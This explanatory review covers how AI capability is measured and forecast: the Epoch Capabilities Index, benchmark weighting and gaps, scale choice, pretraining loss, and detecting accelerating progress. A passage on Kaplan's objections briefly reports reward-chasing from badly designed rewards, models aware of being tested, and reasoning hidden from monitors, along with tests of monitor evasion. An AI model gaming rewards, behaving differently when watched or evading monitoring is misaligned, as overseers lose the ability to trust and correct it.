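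| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has run the newest models on these tests |

The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability model did. Part of that gain probably comes from including people, whom a single scale was bound to describe badly, so the gain doesn't show that the ordinary ECI describes AI models equally badly.

The details are less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and at first the calculation produced different abilities on different runs. The researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. All ten runs then produced the same four abilities, but four runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average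 person in fluid intelligence.

The comparison also soon became outdated. It projected that models would match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027, but on September 2, GPT-6 nearly matched the efficiency of good human players on ARC-AGI-3. An index can still measure AI models' progress without placing people on the same scale, but an ECI score can't show that a model has reached "human level".

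### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judge a measure of ability by how well it predicts models' results on other tasks, a standard psychologists call predictive validity. This is harder than describing results already collected. They had 65 models answer the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so their data has none of the gaps in Epoch's.

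Their equation gives each model one general ability, which counts on every question, and several further abilities, which count more on some questions than on others:

probability of a correct answer = σ(α(θ_g + k·θ − δ))

Here θ_g is the general ability, k·θ is the weighted sum of the other abilities, and δ and α are the question's difficulty and slope. The researchers estimated the questions' properties from 55 models and treated the other ten as new. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models.

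For each new model, the program chose 16 questions one at a time, based on the model's previous answers. It then predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks that none of those questions came from. The predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and by less than 6 after 128 questions. They were more accurate than predictions from a statistical model that assumes a single ability. A version that also took token use into account reached the same 7-point accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

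The fact that 16 answers reveal so much is good evidence that models' scores share a simple structure. But the 112 tasks were new only to the ten test models. The program estimated how hard the tasks were from the other 55 models' answers to them, so the result provides little evidence about kinds of work on which nobody has tested any model. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, include most of today's leading models. A preliminary check suggests that the method works for them too.

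### How much agreement is enough

Defenders of a single index acknowledge that it is incomplete. Ho and colleagues argue that it is still useful, for example for ranking models plausibly and showing long-run trends. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks mostly agree with one another. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

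Epoch warns that these correlations depend on which models are in the data. Almost any test would rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5, so benchmarks with results from many years of models correlate more strongly than those with results only from recent ones.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a model's ability on any one test differs from its general capability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models from several years, whose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between abilities on two tests is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.80. Among this month's leading models, whose general capability has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation is 3²/(3² + 5²), or 0.26, even though the tests are equally good.

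The defence is therefore strong for measuring progress over several years, when general improvement is much larger than the differences between models' profiles. Between two leading models, those differences can easily exceed the gap in general capability, so the defence is weak when the index is used to choose between them.

### Mathematics and programming count for more

Epoch AI does not assign weights to subjects, but some subjects count for more because they have more tests and more models have taken them. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. About a quarter of the benchmarks test mathematics or programming, but these tests made up a larger share of the evidence in the principal component analysis. The squared weights of a component add up to 1, so each squared weight can be read as a benchmark's share of the component. The mathematics and programming tests among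 the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component account for about 43% of that component.

Mathematics and programming are popular with test builders because a program can check the answers. As a result, part of what looks like general capability may be what these two subjects have in common. Other subjects have little influence on the index. For example, the general ECI contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to create a separate cybersecurity index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

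The list now also includes METR's time horizons. They are only one of 59 inputs, but they make any future agreement between the ECI and METR's results slightly circular. ARC-AGI-3 is not on the list, so the jump in its scores in the summer of 2026 did not directly affect the index.

A long list of benchmarks can also contain less independent evidence than its length suggests. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams. If two tests share questions, their results will agree for that reason alone. The review also found that only about half of benchmarks come with an argument that they measure what they are supposed to measure, and combining them into an index doesn't fix this.

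### Leaving out programming

Suppose an index has three programming tests, two mathematics tests and one test of office work. All six have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model P is a programming specialist, while model Q is equally good at everything.

| | Programming (3 tests) | Mathematics (2 tests) | Office work (1 test) | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
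| Model Q | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Because the tests have the same difficulty and slope, a least-squares fit gives each model the capability at which its expected score equals its average score. P's average is 65%, which has log-odds of 0.62. Dividing by the slope puts P 6.2 points above the difficulty, at 156.2. Q's average of 60% puts it at 154.1, about two points below P.

Without the programming tests, P's average falls to 50% and its capability score to 150.0, while Q's score stays at 154.1. Neither model has changed, but at the recent pace of 14 points a year, P goes from nearly two months ahead of Q to three and a half months behind. If the index instead had one test in each subject, both models would average 60% and tie.

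In September 2026, the ranking of two models depended on which benchmarks were counted. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page summarising the researcher's publications, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Claude leads by 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. A company choosing a programming agent by general ECI would have picked the model with the lower software score.

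Epoch AI calculates these subject scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the models' capabilities from the chosen benchmarks only. The scores show where a model is relatively strong, but not whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI.

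### How well the trend withstands changes

Ho and colleagues tested how much their original results depended on such choices. In the table, one of their units is about 24 ECI points.

| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Best models gain 0.55 units a year (13 ECI points) |
| Leave out a random part of the benchmarks, 100 times | Median gain of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 (10 to 15 points) |
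| Add scores from before 2023 | Gain of 0.42 units a year (10 points) |
| Use a straight line with flat ends instead of an S-curve | Almost the same fit (R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864) |
| Define the scale by a benchmark other than WinoGrande | Very small changes in most capabilities |

No single benchmark or small group of them produces the upward trend, so the trend is much more robust than the ranking of two models with similar scores. But leaving out benchmarks at random mostly preserves the mix of subjects. If mathematics and programming dominate the full collection, they will dominate most random selections from it too. Random removal therefore can't show how fast models would have improved on an index made up mainly of, say, office work and video. A better check would leave out whole subjects, one at a time, and compare the trends.

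### Missing scores

Most models have scores on only a small share of the benchmarks. These gaps bias the index's estimates when a score is missing because the model did worse on that benchmark than its general capability would suggest. The index loses almost no information if nobody runs FrontierMath on a weak model that would obviously score zero.

In the example above, suppose P's developer publishes only the three programming results. P's average is then 80%, which corresponds to a capability of 163.9 instead of 156.2. Nearly eight points, or more than six months of progress at the recent pace, come from leaving out three disappointing scores. (Epoch would not list a model with only three scores, but its minimum of four doesn't prevent the same thing on a larger scale.)

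Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards limit this bias less on the older benchmarks, because Epoch uses developer-reported scores for 14 of the 59, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande. These benchmarks strongly affect where early models fall on the scale. If developers left out their worst results, the early models look too capable, and the index understates progress since then.

### Links between old and new tests

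The early part of the scale also depends on the few models that link old tests to new ones. In the four-ability study, the benchmarks that best defined older question answering had no results from models released after mid-2024.

A mistake in such a link affects every comparison across it. If the linking models did better on the old tests than their general capability would predict, the index would underestimate the difficulty of those tests and place all the earlier models too low. Comparisons among early models or among recent ones would still be correct, but the index would overstate the progress between the two groups. More tests of the newest models would not reveal the mistake.

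When Ho and colleagues relaxed their minimum number of benchmarks per model, most estimates hardly changed, but more models ended up with implausibly high or low capabilities. Adding the roughly 100 scores from before 2023 had a larger effect, as the table shows. Progress may have been slower in those years, but the data are too sparse to tell whether it was or whether the early scores are poorly linked to the later ones. In the same data, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 1.0 units against 0.6), contrary to many people's impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the sparse early data may partly explain this.

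To repair the links, Epoch would need models that score well away from both 0% and 100% on an old test and a new one. The strongest current models would not help, because they would get nearly everything right on the old tests. Small recent models would do, as would old models that are still available. This would be fairly cheap, since small models cost little to run.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training specifically for a well-known benchmark. To look for this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from two groups of benchmarks created since 2024. At least one major developer had published a result for each of the nine benchmarks in the first group, which suggests that developers care about them. The researchers found no such results for the ten in the second group.

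Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report than on the others. That is about three ECI points, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the pace given in the paper. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result could easily be due to chance.

This is mildly reassuring, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The test would also miss training that raised scores on both groups without helping with real work, such as practice at answering short, self-contained questions. An average over all models can also hide differences between developers. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than the index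 suggests.

### The best of several settings

Most recent models can run at several levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI used to publish a separate score for each level, so its older data list a value for "GPT-5 mini (medium)". It now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all levels. This is reasonable for measuring the most a model can do, but there may be no single level that achieves all of those scores.

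Taking the maximum also favours models with more attempts. Suppose a model is tested at four equally good settings, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the four scores will be about two points too high on average, while the score of a model tested at one setting will have no such bias. Near the middle of WeirdML's curve, those two points raise the model's ECI by about one point if WeirdML is the only evidence.

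Other details of the test can affect scores more. The Decoder reports an experiment in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of GPQA questions, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved results by up to 11 percentage points. When an index combines scores from several sources, some of the gaps it shows between models may come from how they were tested.

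An index can also depend heavily on whether anyone has checked its benchmarks for errors. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, and now rescales scores on that version so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%. A raw score of 50% becomes 88%, since 50/57 is 0.88. The correction is justified, and it moves a model with that score from the middle of the S-curve to its flat upper part.

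### How to detect drift

Over time, new benchmarks and training methods could raise ECI scores without a matching improvement in the work users care about. The correlation between the index and that work is a poor test for this, because it rises if the comparison includes very weak models and falls if it includes only close rivals, even when nothing is wrong with the index.

A more direct test would compare old and new models with the same index score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI of 150 by definition. If a smaller model from late 2026 also scores 150, the two should do about equally well on a broad set of tasks that the index doesn't include. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of 400 such tasks and the newer model on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks have a slope of 0.1, the newer model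 performs on them like a model with an ECI of 146.

The comparison would need more than one pair of models, since a single newer model might have an unusual profile. If newer models from several developers fell short of older ones with the same ECI, the index would have drifted upwards, and if they did better, it would be understating progress. Either result would matter to users even if nobody knew the cause.

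The tasks should come from the users' own work. A software company could draw them at random from its past projects, and an employer of office staff could do the same with reports and correspondence. The test would need fixed tasks, blind grading, and organisers who keep the tasks private and arrange continued access to older models before their developers withdraw them.

Epoch AI proposes a related test: finding a benchmark of something unusual that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. Choosing tasks at random from real work, before seeing any model's results, would avoid that bias.

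## Why the shape of progress depends on the scale

Even an index that never drifted would leave open how far apart to place the models. An analyst can take logarithms of the scores, stretch the top half of the scale, or apply any other rule that gives better models higher numbers, and the ranking will stay the same. The shape of the trend, however, can change. In general, a straight line stays straight only if the analyst multiplies every value by one constant and adds another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The same models can therefore show steady progress on one scale and explosive progress on another.

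### One series of models on four axes

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each seven ECI points above the last, which is the recent pace of the best models. Each model's expected ARC-AGI score can be calculated from its ECI value using Epoch's difficulty and slope for that benchmark (145.4 and 0.21). If the first model has a time horizon of two minutes, the later models' horizons in hours can be estimated using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points.

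| Month | Score on ARC-AGI | Index | Horizon in hours | Horizon in doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 120 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2% | 127 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 8% | 134 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 28% | 141 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 63% | 148 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 88% | 155 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 36 | 97% | 162 | 11 | 9.4 |
| 42 | 99% | 169 | 30 | 10.8 |

On the benchmark, nothing much happens for a year. The score then shoots up from 8% to 88% in 18 months and flattens again. The index rises in a straight line. In hours, the last model adds more than all the earlier ones put together, and the same was true of each model before it, because the horizon more than doubles every time. The last column is straight again, since it is just the index in other units. (With real tasks it would bend, because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.)

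The post *General capability* argues that METR's measured horizon behaves like an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If so, the exponential growth in horizons reflects a steady rise in score, converted into hours. That doesn't make the hours wrong, but the steepness of the curve is not evidence of explosive growth in some underlying ability.

Some findings hold on every scale. If one company's model matches a rival's score five months later, the lag is five months whether capability is measured in points, hours or any other unit. A sudden change of pace also appears on every scale. Suppose a second scale is a smooth function g of the first, x. Its rate of change is g′(x) times the rate of change of x. Since x is the same just before and just after the break, g′(x) is too, so a threefold jump in pace on one scale is a threefold jump on the other. Gradual acceleration,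 however, depends on the scale, because a different choice of g can remove it. With only a handful of models a year and noisy scores, a sharp break and a gentle curve are hard to tell apart.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about such jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected cases of "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose steeply.

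In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules caused many of the jumps. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, its chance of success is its accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 10 steps right | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
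|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

If an arithmetic answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy per digit still looks very weak, while a move from 80% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. When the Stanford researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols separated each answer from the right one, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for picking the right option.

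Wei answered that people who ask for a sum want the right sum, so an exact match is often the score that matters. The smooth curve may therefore describe the model better but be a worse guide to its usefulness. In a different reply in 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text, instead of by size. They found that on some tasks performance stayed at chance level until prediction passed a certain threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule can't explain every jump.

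A smooth measure doesn't automatically make the jump predictable either. Schaeffer and other colleagues later found that forecasting multiple-choice accuracy requires knowing how much probability the model will put on each wrong option, which is hard to extrapolate from smaller models. The 2023 paper was right that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model, but sudden changes in what people can do with a model can still be real.

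### Growth towards infinity

The last column of the table above raises the possibility that time horizons could grow without limit by a finite date. If a task is a chain of steps and any mistake causes failure, the number of steps a model can manage grows without limit as its accuracy on each step approaches 100%. Some forecasters expect horizons to grow without limit as ability approaches some finite level. They argue that people can take on projects of any length, so some finite level of ability must be enough for all of them. If AI reaches that level on some date, its horizon has to pass every finite length by then. An exponential curve is still finite on any given date, so growth would have to be faster than exponential at some point.

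The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave considerable weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its authors reasoned that someone who can run a one-month project needs few extra skills to run a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may take more. If the first doubling takes time T, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

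Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the time that ten doublings would take at the original pace. The next table starts both curves at a one-hour horizon, with the first doubling taking 4.3 months.

| Years later | Every doubling takes equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| 2 | 49 hours | 220 hours |
| 3 | 340 hours | 170,000 hours |
| 3.6 | 1,000 hours | No limit |

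After a year the curves differ by about a quarter, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, about a factor of two. After three years one curve has reached two months of full-time work and the other about 86 years. The data could therefore distinguish the curves only shortly before the difference between them becomes very important.

The argument is weakest where it infers an infinite horizon on METR's definition from an AI being "good enough for any length". People have a finite horizon by that definition because they often abandon or botch long projects, so an AI exactly as reliable as people at every length would have the same finite horizon. Its horizon would be unlimited only under the rival definition, which is the longest task on which the AI still beats people.

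An infinite horizon also requires errors to vanish, or at least fade as a task goes on. If the error rate per step falls linearly over time, the horizon becomes infinite on the date the rate reaches zero. If the rate instead halves every few months, it never reaches zero, and the horizon grows exponentially for as long as the halving continues. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes make fewer fatal ones, but that alone doesn't show which of these paths their error rate is following.

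METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

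This result counts against the hyperbola more than against *AI 2027*. On the simplest hyperbola, where the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left, each doubling takes half as long as the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last, so the curve stays close to an exponential for years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* ran a stricter test, comparing curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the log horizon and the ECI better than the other candidates, which included a hyperbola.

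### How the AI 2027 curve has fared

The faster-than-exponential curve published with *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025. No model was close to that by then, and Claude Mythos Preview reached it only in April 2026.

A fair comparison needs the forecasts that plain exponentials would have given. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, which would have to double 3.6 times to reach four hours. The two doubling times below come from METR's March 2025 paper. The first was measured on 50% horizons, so using it here assumes that 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace.

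| Forecast | Date of a four-hour 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* curve | End of 2025 |
| Doubling every 143 days (models from 2024 on) | September 2026 |
| Doubling every 204 days (models from 2019 on) | April 2027 |
| Measured (Mythos Preview) | April 2026 |

The *AI 2027* curve predicted this horizon about four months too early, the faster exponential about five months too late, and the long-run exponential a year too late. A factor-of-two error in Mythos Preview's measured horizon would shift the result by one doubling, or nearly five months at the faster pace, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The measurement therefore doesn't show which of the first two forecasts is more accurate, but it is evidence against the third.

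The published curve's authors have said that it was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5's result didn't strongly contradict the paths to very capable AI in 2027 that the full model produced. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* judges the curve by OpenAI's internal work, but that work can't show which curve describes METR's tasks.

### Pretraining loss, an axis without tasks

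Ability can also be measured without any tasks. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage is pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N)·Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

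In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is a held-out part of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%.

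The long flat stretch in the loss surprised many readers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over most of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the 50% horizon went from 4 minutes to about three hours. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

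Part of the flatness could come from the measurement. OpenAI switched to a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher. That would raise a loss of 0.81 to 0.90, a bigger change than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so for comparisons between companies. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's text, and this figure is directly comparable because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer.

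Then the loss curve began to fall much more steeply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, similarly attributes it to OpenAI having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefiting from two years of research at once. If so, the bend is partly a delayed catch-up, and extending the new line would overstate the future pace.

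### Kaplan's comparison of loss and the index

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released the company's model losses. 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
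|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each uses its own text and units. Even within each company, rescaling the losses would not reproduce the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so the two measures rank these models differently. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

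The February 2026 bend in the loss trend supports the same conclusion. If one smooth curve connected loss to the ECI, a sevenfold change in the pace of loss would also appear in the ECI. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found no comparable acceleration there. The relation between the two measures must have shifted, probably because reinforcement learning had been raising the ECI while loss stayed flat.

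Pachocki knows that loss misses such gains, but he proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it covers a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It is also available before reinforcement learning starts, so it might give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be.

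Kaplan's first objection to a limit based on loss, shown in the table, is that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers pay for the abilities behind an index score rather than for low loss, so a company that really lowered its score would hurt its own sales.

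The third objection concerns safety. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

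### What could make one scale better than another

Equal steps on a scale may not be equally important, even if the scale has an appealing natural unit, such as an hour or a probability. A language model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text, has an unknown floor above zero because text contains some randomness that no model can predict. OpenAI expects small gains near this floor to correspond to large leaps in ability.

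Loss is measured in a natural unit, but the value of a further fall could still depend considerably on the floor, which is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that ability rises linearly as the logarithm of the loss's distance from the floor falls. The loss fell by 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by another 0.029 to reach 0.732 in OpenAI's unreleased November model. A further fall of 0.042, to 0.69, would be worth 87% as much as the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra if the floor were 0.65, and 46% as much if it were 0.5.

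Stable prediction is a better criterion for forecasters. The log horizon and the ECI have been close enough to straight, at least over a few years at a time, for extrapolation to give useful forecasts. Extrapolating loss worked badly. At its pace before 2026, loss would have taken more than six years to fall from o3's 0.902 to 0.761, but it took 19 months. A straight line in the past is weak evidence on its own, however, because an analyst who tries enough scales will always find one on which the past looks straight. A forecast made in advance is a much better test. Errors in hours, points and loss can't be compared directly, but errors in dates can, so forecasters should use each scale to predict when a model will first match a named milestone.

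People deciding what to do about AI most need to know how a measure relates to consequences, which often come in steps. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once their loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss alone caused the results, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. A nearly complete proof doesn't settle an open problem, so the all-or-nothing score that the Stanford researchers criticised is the right one for counting solved problems.

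The same is true for a company that wants to automate one job. If that job resembles the benchmark in the first table, the 18 months in which the score climbs from 8% to 88% matter most, even if the index rises in a straight line. The index or the loss is more useful to a regulator worried about many abilities, some of them untested. The regulator still has to find out separately what happens at each level, because no choice of axis shows this.

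## Whether progress has sped up

A sudden change of pace appears on every smooth scale, so analysts can look for one without first agreeing on the best unit. They have found two possible cases. In 2024, time horizons and the ECI both began to rise about twice as fast as before. In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The evidence for the 2024 change is fairly strong. The change at Anthropic is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it may partly be a delayed version of the change at OpenAI in 2024.

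### How to fit a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a date at which a fitted trend line changes slope. The simplest formula is:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is a model's release date, τ is the breakpoint and b is the slope before it. The last term is zero until τ and then grows, so the slope after τ is b + c, and progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b. For a given τ, least squares finds the best a, b and c. A computer can try every possible τ and keep the one with the smallest errors.

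The two lines have to meet at τ, so the formula cannot represent a one-off jump, in which one model scores well above the old line and its successors improve at the old pace. Fitting the formula to such data produces a change of slope instead. If the data contain both a jump and a change of slope, the fitted change tends to come too early. For example, if the slope rises by 8 points a year and the later line also starts two points higher, the lines cross about three months before the real change.

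The slope after a break usually depends on only a few models. If five models are spread evenly over six months and each is typically two ECI points off the true line, a slope fitted to them has a standard error of about 5 points a year, so a true pace of 14 could easily be estimated as 9 or 19. With nine models spread over a full year, the standard error falls to about 2.

An analyst who picks the date after seeing the scores can get very different answers from the same models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes that Anthropic calculated around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, in points per year on its internal index.

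| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Mythos Preview came out 4.4 months after Opus 4.5, and a slope of 28.8 points per year adds 10.6 points in that time. It came out two months after Opus 4.6, and a slope of 67.4 points per year adds 11.3 points in that time. The rise is nearly the same from either breakpoint, but the ratio more than doubles with the later one because the rise takes place in less than half the time.

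A slow stretch in the baseline also inflates the ratio. If a company gains 20 points one year, 10 the next and 20 the year after, its pace has doubled since the second year but is the same as in the first.

### Detecting a simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew when and by how much progress sped up. In a typical run they generated about 600 models over ten years, with capability rising steadily until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks rose at the original pace throughout. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores and fitted a breakpoint, concentrating on the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes after and before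 the breakpoint passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

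The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, an alarm would raise the probability of an acceleration from 10% to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

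Two to three months is also optimistic for smaller data sets. The simulated industry released about 60 models a year, while METR's original trend line used 12 leading models released over six years. A single company has far fewer releases than the whole industry, so a change in its rate of progress takes longer to confirm.

### The speed-up of 2024

On real benchmark scores, the method found a breakpoint in April 2024. The record score rose by 0.352 units (about 8 ECI points) per year before that date and by 0.689 units (about 17 ECI points) per year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen. When they added the sparse scores from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

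Time horizons sped up by a similar factor. *METR Time Horizons* puts their growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since.

| Period | Time horizon doubles every | ECI rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change in 2024 | About 7 months | 8 points a year |
| After it, in data up to 2025 | 3 to 5 months, depending on the tasks | 17 points a year |
| Estimates from 2026 | 3.6 months (TH2) | 14 points a year since September 2024 |

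The seven-month figure comes from METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, which includes some of the faster period. The two ECI figures for the period after the break differ because they are based on different editions of the index and start from different dates.

The most likely cause is reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and every model that set a record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The fitted break comes several months too early for this explanation. But if reasoning models brought a sudden jump in capability as well as faster growth, a formula that allows only a change in slope would date the break too early.

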